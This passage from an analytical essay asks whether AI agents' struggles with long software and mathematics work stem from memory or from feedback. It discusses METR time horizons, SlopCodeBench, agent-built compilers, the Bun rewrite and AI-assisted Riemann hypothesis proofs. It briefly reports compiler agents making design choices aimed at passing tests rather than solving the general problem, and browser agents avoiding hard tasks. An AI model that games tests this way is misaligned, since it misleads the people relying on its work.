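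This is a problem for the view that the shallow depth of a single pass holds models back, because written reasoning adds depth. The training explanation does better, since it predicts weakness wherever the results of a decision arrive too late to affect the reward. A third possibility is that the information needed to choose well doesn't exist yet when the choice has to be made. An experienced designer also has to guess in such cases, but can draw on years of seeing how similar choices turned out. If so, learning that lasts might help more than a new architecture or more reasoning.

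### What compaction loses

Small losses add up when an agent repeatedly summarizes its context. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

Removing old text can also help. Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns in the running-sum task, and it lasted longer when it saw fewer turns because there were fewer old errors to copy. This did no harm because the model needed only the latest total. Removing old text is riskier in software, where a decision made in the first week may matter again in the tenth.

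Measurements of compaction in software come from single repository issues, where the losses are small. Li and colleagues' model, once trained to summarise, did slightly better than the version with twice the window. On tasks of this size, the evidence favours the training explanation, that a model can learn what to keep, over the architectural explanation, that a model with a limited window must lose something it needs.

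But tests would miss a loss like Patel's undone optimisation, because the slower code can still pass. To measure that loss, researchers could record the reasons for an agent's decisions early in a project, compact its context several times, and then request a change that the agent can make safely only if it still knows those reasons. They could compare it with a second agent that has the complete transcript in a searchable file, to see how much of the loss better tools could prevent.

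### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

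P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. If b were 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long. The horizon doesn't describe how long the agent itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that they complete.

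This measure is relevant to the argument from memory because METR doesn't count work as a long task if someone could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If transformers couldn't keep track of such work beyond some length, the horizon should level off.

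The horizon has kept rising so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly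 every 3.6 months.

The figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Few people have done the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November set are also estimates. The figures also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

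Two outside analyses help show which results are solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

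### Long tasks and tasks that are hard to check

Length may not be the main problem, because models did badly on some short tasks in METR's update that require judgement. If length were the main problem, these tasks should be easier than a week of programming. In one task, models designed evaluations for METR's own research. Faisal reports that none of the evaluations was good enough to use, although METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, it had placed every model clearly below. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With only a few such tasks, it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them.

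The training explanation predicts this pattern. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. An architectural limit on memory would not by itself explain why models can do a week of checkable work but struggle to judge an argument a few pages long.

The most pessimistic figures come from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon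 grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

A horizon at 80% is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than one task in five were impossible at every length, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection, and impossible tasks probably account for some of the gap. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

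Real work is harder to check than METR's tasks, which supports the training explanation. It also depends more on private knowledge, which fits Byrnes's prediction that models would take on longer and longer self-contained tasks but keep struggling with a company's own tangled systems. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, so they don't measure how much familiarity helps. METR could also time employees who had worked on a codebase for years, and compare them with newcomers and agents on changes that the same tests could check. The gap between employees and newcomers would show how much private knowledge matters. If an agent did about as well as the newcomers but much worse than the employees, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

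## The evidence from software design

Suppose someone asks a programmer for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Later versions will have to search JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, fix the code they find, and finally handle Go, Rust and Java, but the programmer doesn't know that yet. If details of Python are scattered through the first version, most of these requests will mean rewriting large parts of it. If one part reads the language and another does the searching, supporting Go will mostly mean writing a new reader.

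Designing software largely means deciding where one part of a program ends and another begins, guessing what will change, and keeping the central idea intact through many later edits. None of this affects whether the first version works.

### What a passing test leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, involves very little design. As Epoch AI explains, the model's patch has to pass the tests that check the fix, as well as tests that the program passed before. People chose the program's structure years earlier, and nobody builds on the model's patch afterwards.

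The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) check one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works. It seems to be far more common for tests to accept a patch that the project's maintainers would refuse.

In March 2026, METR published a study of both problems. It hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. But they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

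That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. So writing code that maintainers want is at least partly a separate skill from writing code that passes tests.

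The models had only one attempt, while people normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit. All five models are more than a year old.

This study is useful for the dispute about memory because its tasks were small. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the agents did not have to keep track of a long project. The maintainers did have years of familiarity with their projects, which fits Byrnes's argument about private knowledge. But the agents had access to the surrounding code, and an agent can learn many of a project's conventions by reading it.

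### Programs that have to grow

The code-search tool is one of 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench*, which tests design more directly. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. The agent receives new requirements at each checkpoint and has to extend the program it wrote for the earlier ones. The requirements describe only how the program should behave, so the agent has to choose the structure that it will later build on.

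None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This measure is harsh because the tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the tests of behaviour explicitly described in the requirements at 66.8%. Across all the models, the rate of passing all the tests of explicitly described behaviour fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the final one.

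Later requirements may simply be harder, so the researchers also measured the code itself. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in complicated functions. Each function has a weight of

C√L,

where L is its number of lines and C counts the independent paths through it, which increases with every branch. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with C above 10.

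For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines weighs 12 × √100 = 120. Eight functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each weigh 15 apiece, or 120 in total. A program made of these nine functions has an erosion of 0.5. If the agent meets a new requirement by expanding the big function to 18 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.44.

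The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of needlessly long code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a separate function. Duplication almost doubled over the course of a run, while patterns of needlessly long code barely became more frequent. So the code got worse because the agents copied code where a designer would have reorganised it, not because they wrote worse individual lines.

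For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The table gives the results for the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Code | Checkpoints with every test passed | Checkpoints with all new tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
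| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GitHub projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The GitHub projects also decayed, as Naur would have expected, but less often and more slowly than the AI-written programs. Erosion rose in 53% of them, typically by about a fifth as much per step. The comparison is rough because even the late checkpoints changed the equivalent of 30% of a program's lines, and few established projects change that quickly. AI may also have written some of the recent code in the GitHub projects.

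OpenAI's models produced cleaner code with almost every release, while the code from Anthropic's models got slightly worse. If the transformer's design determined how fast code decays, the two families probably wouldn't have moved in opposite directions. Differences in training are a more natural explanation, although neither company publishes its architecture in enough detail to rule out other causes.

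The experiment with written advice casts some doubt on the measures. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion and verbosity both fell to 0.21, which is well below the GitHub projects' average for erosion and close to their average for verbosity. These programs should have been easier to extend if low erosion meant good design, but the share of checkpoints with every test passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. An agent can split a program into many small functions without finding good boundaries between them.

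We can't tell from SlopCodeBench whether the problem is a lack of memory or a lack of feedback, because the agents have neither. They start every checkpoint in a new session with only the files from earlier ones, much like the programmers who inherited Naur's compiler. They also can't see the tests. A version with four groups of agents would help separate the two explanations. One group would get the full record of its earlier sessions, one the tests, one both, and one neither. It would also help to replace an agent's program halfway through with a well-designed one that behaves identically. If the agent then did much better, the obstacle had been its own earlier design, not the difficulty of the new requirements.

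Deng and colleagues, whom *SlopCodeBench* cites, found a similar decline. Agents built on their own code through 98 milestones from existing projects, and their pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. Both experiments predate the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages are probably out of date.

### A compiler and a browser

Large projects by teams of agents have gone better than these benchmarks would suggest. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for Anthropic in early 2026. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as programs such as SQLite and Redis. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

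No agent worked on the compiler for longer than one session. Each began with no memory of earlier work and had to learn the state of the project from the code and from notes that Carlini had instructed the agents to keep. On average, a session added 50 lines to the final program. The project did not fail early on, which suggests that a large program can stay coherent even if its builders don't keep a mental model of it from start to finish.

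Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design, such as the intermediate form that the compiler translates programs into before optimising them. He put most of his effort into tests and feedback. He also assigned one agent to merge duplicated code, because models often rewrite functions that already exist, and another to criticise the design and restructure the program.

Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, studied the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The first major commit already contained the basic structure, and the agents succeeded in preserving it across the whole system through many edits.

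The compiler is weaker evidence about choosing boundaries. Programmers have refined the standard structure of a compiler for decades, and Lattner thinks the model learned it from existing compilers and more or less translated parts of them into Rust. He saw nothing novel in the result. He also found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests. The project's bug reports seem to confirm this.

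Progress eventually stalled, as new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that worked, even after Carlini added stricter automatic testing. Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than those built with GCC, the standard free compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. Starting Linux on ordinary PCs also requires 16-bit code. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB of it where Linux allows 32 KB, so it hands that step to GCC. Carlini judged that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. That limit was specific to the model, since Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, could not write a compiler that worked on any large real program.

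Cursor's web browser is ten times the size and much less finished. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Only days earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029 (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Cursor's version was not yet a full browser, and Fortune (2026) described it as buggy and incomplete.

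Lin's team first gave all the agents equal status. The agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work. The team then divided them into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without considering the rest of the project. This solved most of the coordination problems. GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. GPT-5.2 is also newer, which may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that planning a large program takes abilities that practice at coding tasks doesn't fully provide.

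New agents could still understand and improve the browser's code after it had grown to a million lines. Agents that ran for too long were a bigger problem, and Lin reports that the system needed regular fresh starts to prevent "drift and tunnel vision". This is hard to reconcile with the view that agents fail mainly because they forget. An agent that kept its context apparently did worse than one that read the code afresh, perhaps because old mistakes and abandoned plans in the context influenced its later work.

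Neither project shows how well agents respond to change over the years, which was the real test for Naur's compiler. An OpenAI project comes somewhat closer to that test. In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo describes a product of about a million lines that a team there built over five months without writing any code by hand. It has daily users inside the company and testers outside it, so the agents had to keep changing a program that people already relied on. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But people directed the agents throughout ("Humans steer. Agents execute."), so the product can't show whether agents could have managed the design alone.

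### Copying an existing design

The most impressive later case is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the original in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this often caused small memory leaks and occasionally crashes. The Rust language rules out many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in 2025.

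Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the rewrite would have cost $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed about a year. The new version went into Claude Code in June. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), startup was 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

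Sumner deliberately kept the old architecture. The new program had to look like a mechanical translation, and he left any tidying for later. He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude turned the results into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, 64 agents worked in parallel. Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

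The agents had unusually good feedback. Bun's tests contain a million separate checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well for the old and new versions. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed overnight. Two other agents reviewed every change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner's setup had them assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice.

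One part of the work did require more than translation. Rust code must make clear how long each piece of memory stays in use, and the Zig code often didn't. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure, proposed an answer, had two other agents check it, and recorded the result in a file. They therefore recovered, from the code alone, some of what the original programmers knew, which Naur thought extremely difficult. But answers about memory can be checked against the code, which may hold no trace of why the programmers chose one architecture over another. Sumner, who knew the program better than anyone, also looked over the file.

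Gergely thinks other teams could repeat this if they had a motivated engineer who knew the codebase very well, an extremely robust set of tests and plenty of money for tokens. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". Cursor's agents did a similar job, moving the company's own editor from one interface framework to another over three weeks. They added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but Lin writes that it still needed careful review.

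Rebuilding old video games provides an even stricter check. Hobbyists start with a finished game's machine code and try to write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. In October, decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, announced that it was shutting down because AI had overwhelmed the community. Its administrator, known as Encounter, said that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra follow complex directions far better and write more natural code (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

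A perfect match is weak evidence of good design, because many different source programs compile to the same bytes. Willison quotes a hobbyist rebuilding the game Snowboard Kids 2 who also wants the code to look like something a developer of the time might have written, with simple logic and sensible data structures. No program can check this automatically. Encounter praises the models but says they write natural code "with enough guidance" and that the process still needs human input and code review.

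Encounter also complains that people use AI to rush out "half-baked, barely-functional" ports of games to other platforms. A port can't match the original byte for byte, because it runs on a different machine. The agents' work may be worse here because it can't be checked this way, but the people who release the ports may also put little effort into them.

### Is the obstacle memory or feedback?

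The availability of automatic checks explains agents' performance much better than their lack of lasting memory does. Agents successfully translated half a million lines of Bun, where they could run a million checks. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' small patches that passed the tests, which didn't measure whether a patch suited the project. If lasting memory determined how well agents do, they should be good at small changes and bad at large programs.

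In their biggest successes, the agents also had a design to copy. The C compiler took its structure from earlier compilers, and Bun took its structure from the Zig version. An existing program usually provides both a design and a way to check the copy, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two mattered more.

An episode from the compiler project comes closer to separating memory from feedback. While the agents were fixing failures in independent tests, each could work on a different one. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel and left only a random selection of files to the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in those files. The agents could now find different bugs in parallel, and eventually their compiler handled the whole kernel.

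The better check must have made the difference, because the agents' memory had not changed. They still ran the same model, started each session from scratch and used the same kind of notes. But the new check also broke one large problem into many small ones. An agent no longer had to work out how a failure in one part of the kernel might come from another, so it had less to keep in mind.

Other parts of the same project show that an automatic check isn't enough. The speed of a compiled program is easy to measure, and Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiler's output more efficient, but it was still slower than GCC's unoptimised output. The 32 KB limit on the 16-bit code is just as easy to check, and the agents couldn't meet it. Fixing these problems may require changes to several parts of the compiler at once, which would fit the view that agents struggle to keep track of a whole system.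 The problems may also just have been too hard for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share doubled in seven months, which gives no sign of a ceiling for tasks of this length. But success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the failed tasks as complex coding tasks.

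If only automatic checks mattered, we might expect the opposite result, because engineers can measure the speed of serving code and compare its output with that of the previous version, whereas it may take days to find out whether an agent monitoring a training run missed a warning sign. Serving code is part of a large private system whose components depend on each other, so the low figure fits Byrnes's prediction that models will struggle most where a newcomer would be lost. But writing this code may be harder than watching a training run, even for an engineer who knows the system well. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to report how often its newly hired engineers succeed at the same tasks.

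## The evidence from mathematics

Lean can check a proof of any length but not whether a definition is useful, so mathematics lets us study long reasoning and theory-building separately. In 2026, language models contributed to some extremely long arguments, but it is much less clear whether they have built any theory.

### Two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

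which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no value. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann thought it very likely that they all lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2, and this became known as the Riemann hypothesis. While nobody could prove it, mathematicians tried to show that at least some share of the zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974, and by 2020 the record was five twelfths, just over 41.6%.

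In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, all copies of the same model. They ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going", and the two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

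*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) describes the search, in which Claude gave each of 23 agents a different approach and told them to name the first step they couldn't justify. The agents also had to try their methods on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to have zeros off the critical line. If a method "proved" the Riemann hypothesis for one of those functions, it had to be wrong.

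Most approaches failed, and the successful one began as an attempt to prove something else. An agent was trying to put an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues of some matrices. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors.) The attempt gave nothing useful, but the agent noticed that counting the positive eigenvalues seemed to prove that half of the zeros are on the line.

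The argument is short enough to sketch. Take a long stretch with N zeros. Let s be the number of different zeros on the line, and p the number of pairs off it, since zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Claude used a matrix that one can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. The calculation from the zeros shows that each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off the line. The calculation from the primes shows that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality, at least N²/(4N/3) = 3N/4 of the eigenvalues must then be positive, so

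s + p ≥ 3N/4.

But s + 2p is at most N, because each pair accounts for two zeros. Subtracting the first inequality from the second shows that p is at most N/4, so s is at least N/2.

Claude told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three reviewing agents, which worked separately and each looked for a particular kind of mistake. After the argument passed, Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher. Another agent found a sharper inequality for the matrix, which gave two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised this to 67.2%. After ten independent reviews, Claude concluded that the result needed "a human analytic number theorist". Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied it, and Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a version that Lean could check.

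Models had been much worse at rejecting their own bad ideas a few months earlier. In February, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions under the name First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in his essay "Mathematics in the library of Babel" (quoted in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*), estimated that AI systems had together solved six to eight of the questions but had also generated a huge amount of garbage. Even the best systems seemed unable to reliably detect their own nonsense. The zeta run had more elaborate reviewing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

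No single agent needed to remember the whole search. The output was far too long for an ordinary context window, and Claude deliberately withheld earlier work from the reviewers. This suits a search in which most attempts are independent. The resulting proof is short, though, so the run is better evidence about long searches than about long arguments in which each step depends on many others.

### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

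Claude's paper also shows that arguments using the same kind of information about the zeros can't get beyond about 68.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof that Alpöge announced on November 20 used a different approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof.

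The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on the multiplicity of zeros. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at 2, because its first two derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted with multiplicity, so if each has multiplicity three, there are at most d/3 distinct zeros. The higher the multiplicity, the fewer zeros there can be. But nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity in the original problem.

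In a toy setting, Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of which he describes as "already new and shocking". He then guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, where they considered theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another with different symmetries. Each lift could imitate some multiplicity, so a chain of lifts could imitate a lot of it. For a weighted sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge picked out this proposal as the line that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

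An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the finished argument into three stages:

1. The chains of theta lifts, together with other tools from number theory, show that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x, throughout long ranges of x.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, these sums would have to break that limit somewhere, so it has none.
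3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so it has none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on November 16. So the work took about six weeks, although Alpöge directed it for much of that time.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and had run several independent checkers on the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports another check, which found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other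 declarations that the result depends on.

Many reports also described a written proof of more than 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called it a joke. He had made the document as long as he could because he found big numbers funny and couldn't produce anything readable anyway. The actual length was about 60,000 pages. Neither figure is a good measure of how hard the theorem is. Alpöge guessed that most of the material was unnecessary, and the later version of 76,000 lines of Lean proves the same theorems.

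### A proof without an explanation

By early December, there was still no complete account of the proof that a mathematician could read. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with help from three companies' AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. It marks what it takes from the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the main arithmetic bound, which is the hard part. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk about the proof in a Cambridge lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

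McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians normally learn that a theorem is true by following the reasons for it, so it is unusual for them to be certain, as they are here, without knowing those reasons.

Could Claude have done this without some kind of lasting picture of the argument? Lean's checks explain why the details are reliable, but they can only reject steps that don't work. They don't show that theta lifts are worth trying, or how long a chain of them should be.

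Alpöge supplied part of the overall plan through his toy setting. He can't have supplied all of it, because he announced the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics it uses. So for the last part of the work, either Claude had some grasp of the plan, or notes and Lean files held enough of it for each new session to carry on. Either way, the system as a whole sustained a very long argument. Detailed transcripts like those Anthropic published of the zeta run would help to distinguish the two possibilities, because they would show how often Claude made a strategic choice that fitted parts of the argument no longer in its context.

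### New connections between old ideas

Of the 377 results that OpenAI announced on October 6, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis had the clearest bearing on theory-building. This statement is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it allows zeros off the critical line, but it keeps them all at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip, where the real part is 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts managed to work through this proof, unlike most other recent AI proofs. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the "vast majority" of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker statement.

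The proof relied on connections between existing ideas that nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

This shows that a model can settle a famous question without building any theory. The model may have been able to build one, but the problem turned out not to require it. A fair test would need a problem that nobody can solve with existing concepts, and this case suggests that even experts can't identify such problems in advance.

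The zeta result contained a fairly small new idea. Other mathematicians had already shown that the calculation with the primes didn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis, and had asked in print what would follow if the rest of the argument could avoid it too. Claude answered by interpreting an existing sum as a statement about a matrix. According to its paper, this was the only new ingredient, and everything else came from earlier work. The idea supplied a missing step in an existing approach but didn't give mathematicians a new kind of object to study.

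The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Most of the tools listed in the illustrated guide, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, are established. But using a chain of lifts whose length grows with the sum may be a new technique, and Alpöge describes some of the ideas from the toy setting as new. Erdős's random colouring was also a step in one proof until other people began to use it widely, and nobody can yet tell whether they will do the same with the chain of lifts.

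No definition that a language model introduced appears to have entered mathematicians' common vocabulary so far.

### What mathematicians thought before November

The sceptical judgements from earlier in 2026 agree most about theory-building. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the First Proof team, said he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* quotes him and agrees, but warns that this could change quickly.

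Litt noticed that people solving the First Proof problems often invented useful objects and terminology to capture what they were doing, while "the models usually just plow ahead". He also found that the main ideas and obstacles were usually easy to identify in people's solutions but often completely unclear in the models'.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) considered whether the models' strength is finding counterexamples. He wrote in August, shortly after OpenAI announced ten major results. One of them, on Ramsey's theorem with k colours instead of two, showed that the number of points needed to guarantee a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime, and he counted the result as a counterexample, along with those on the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures.

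He stressed that models can also prove difficult statements, and that it is surprisingly hard to define what counts as a counterexample. For instance, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are not such sums, but nobody would say he had found a counterexample. So the logical form of a statement isn't enough to explain which problems suit a language model.

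Gowers expected his article to become outdated quickly, and parts of it did. He argued that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would produce a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI released 377 results at once. The proofs of the quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses also show that the models' greatest successes are no longer mostly counterexamples.

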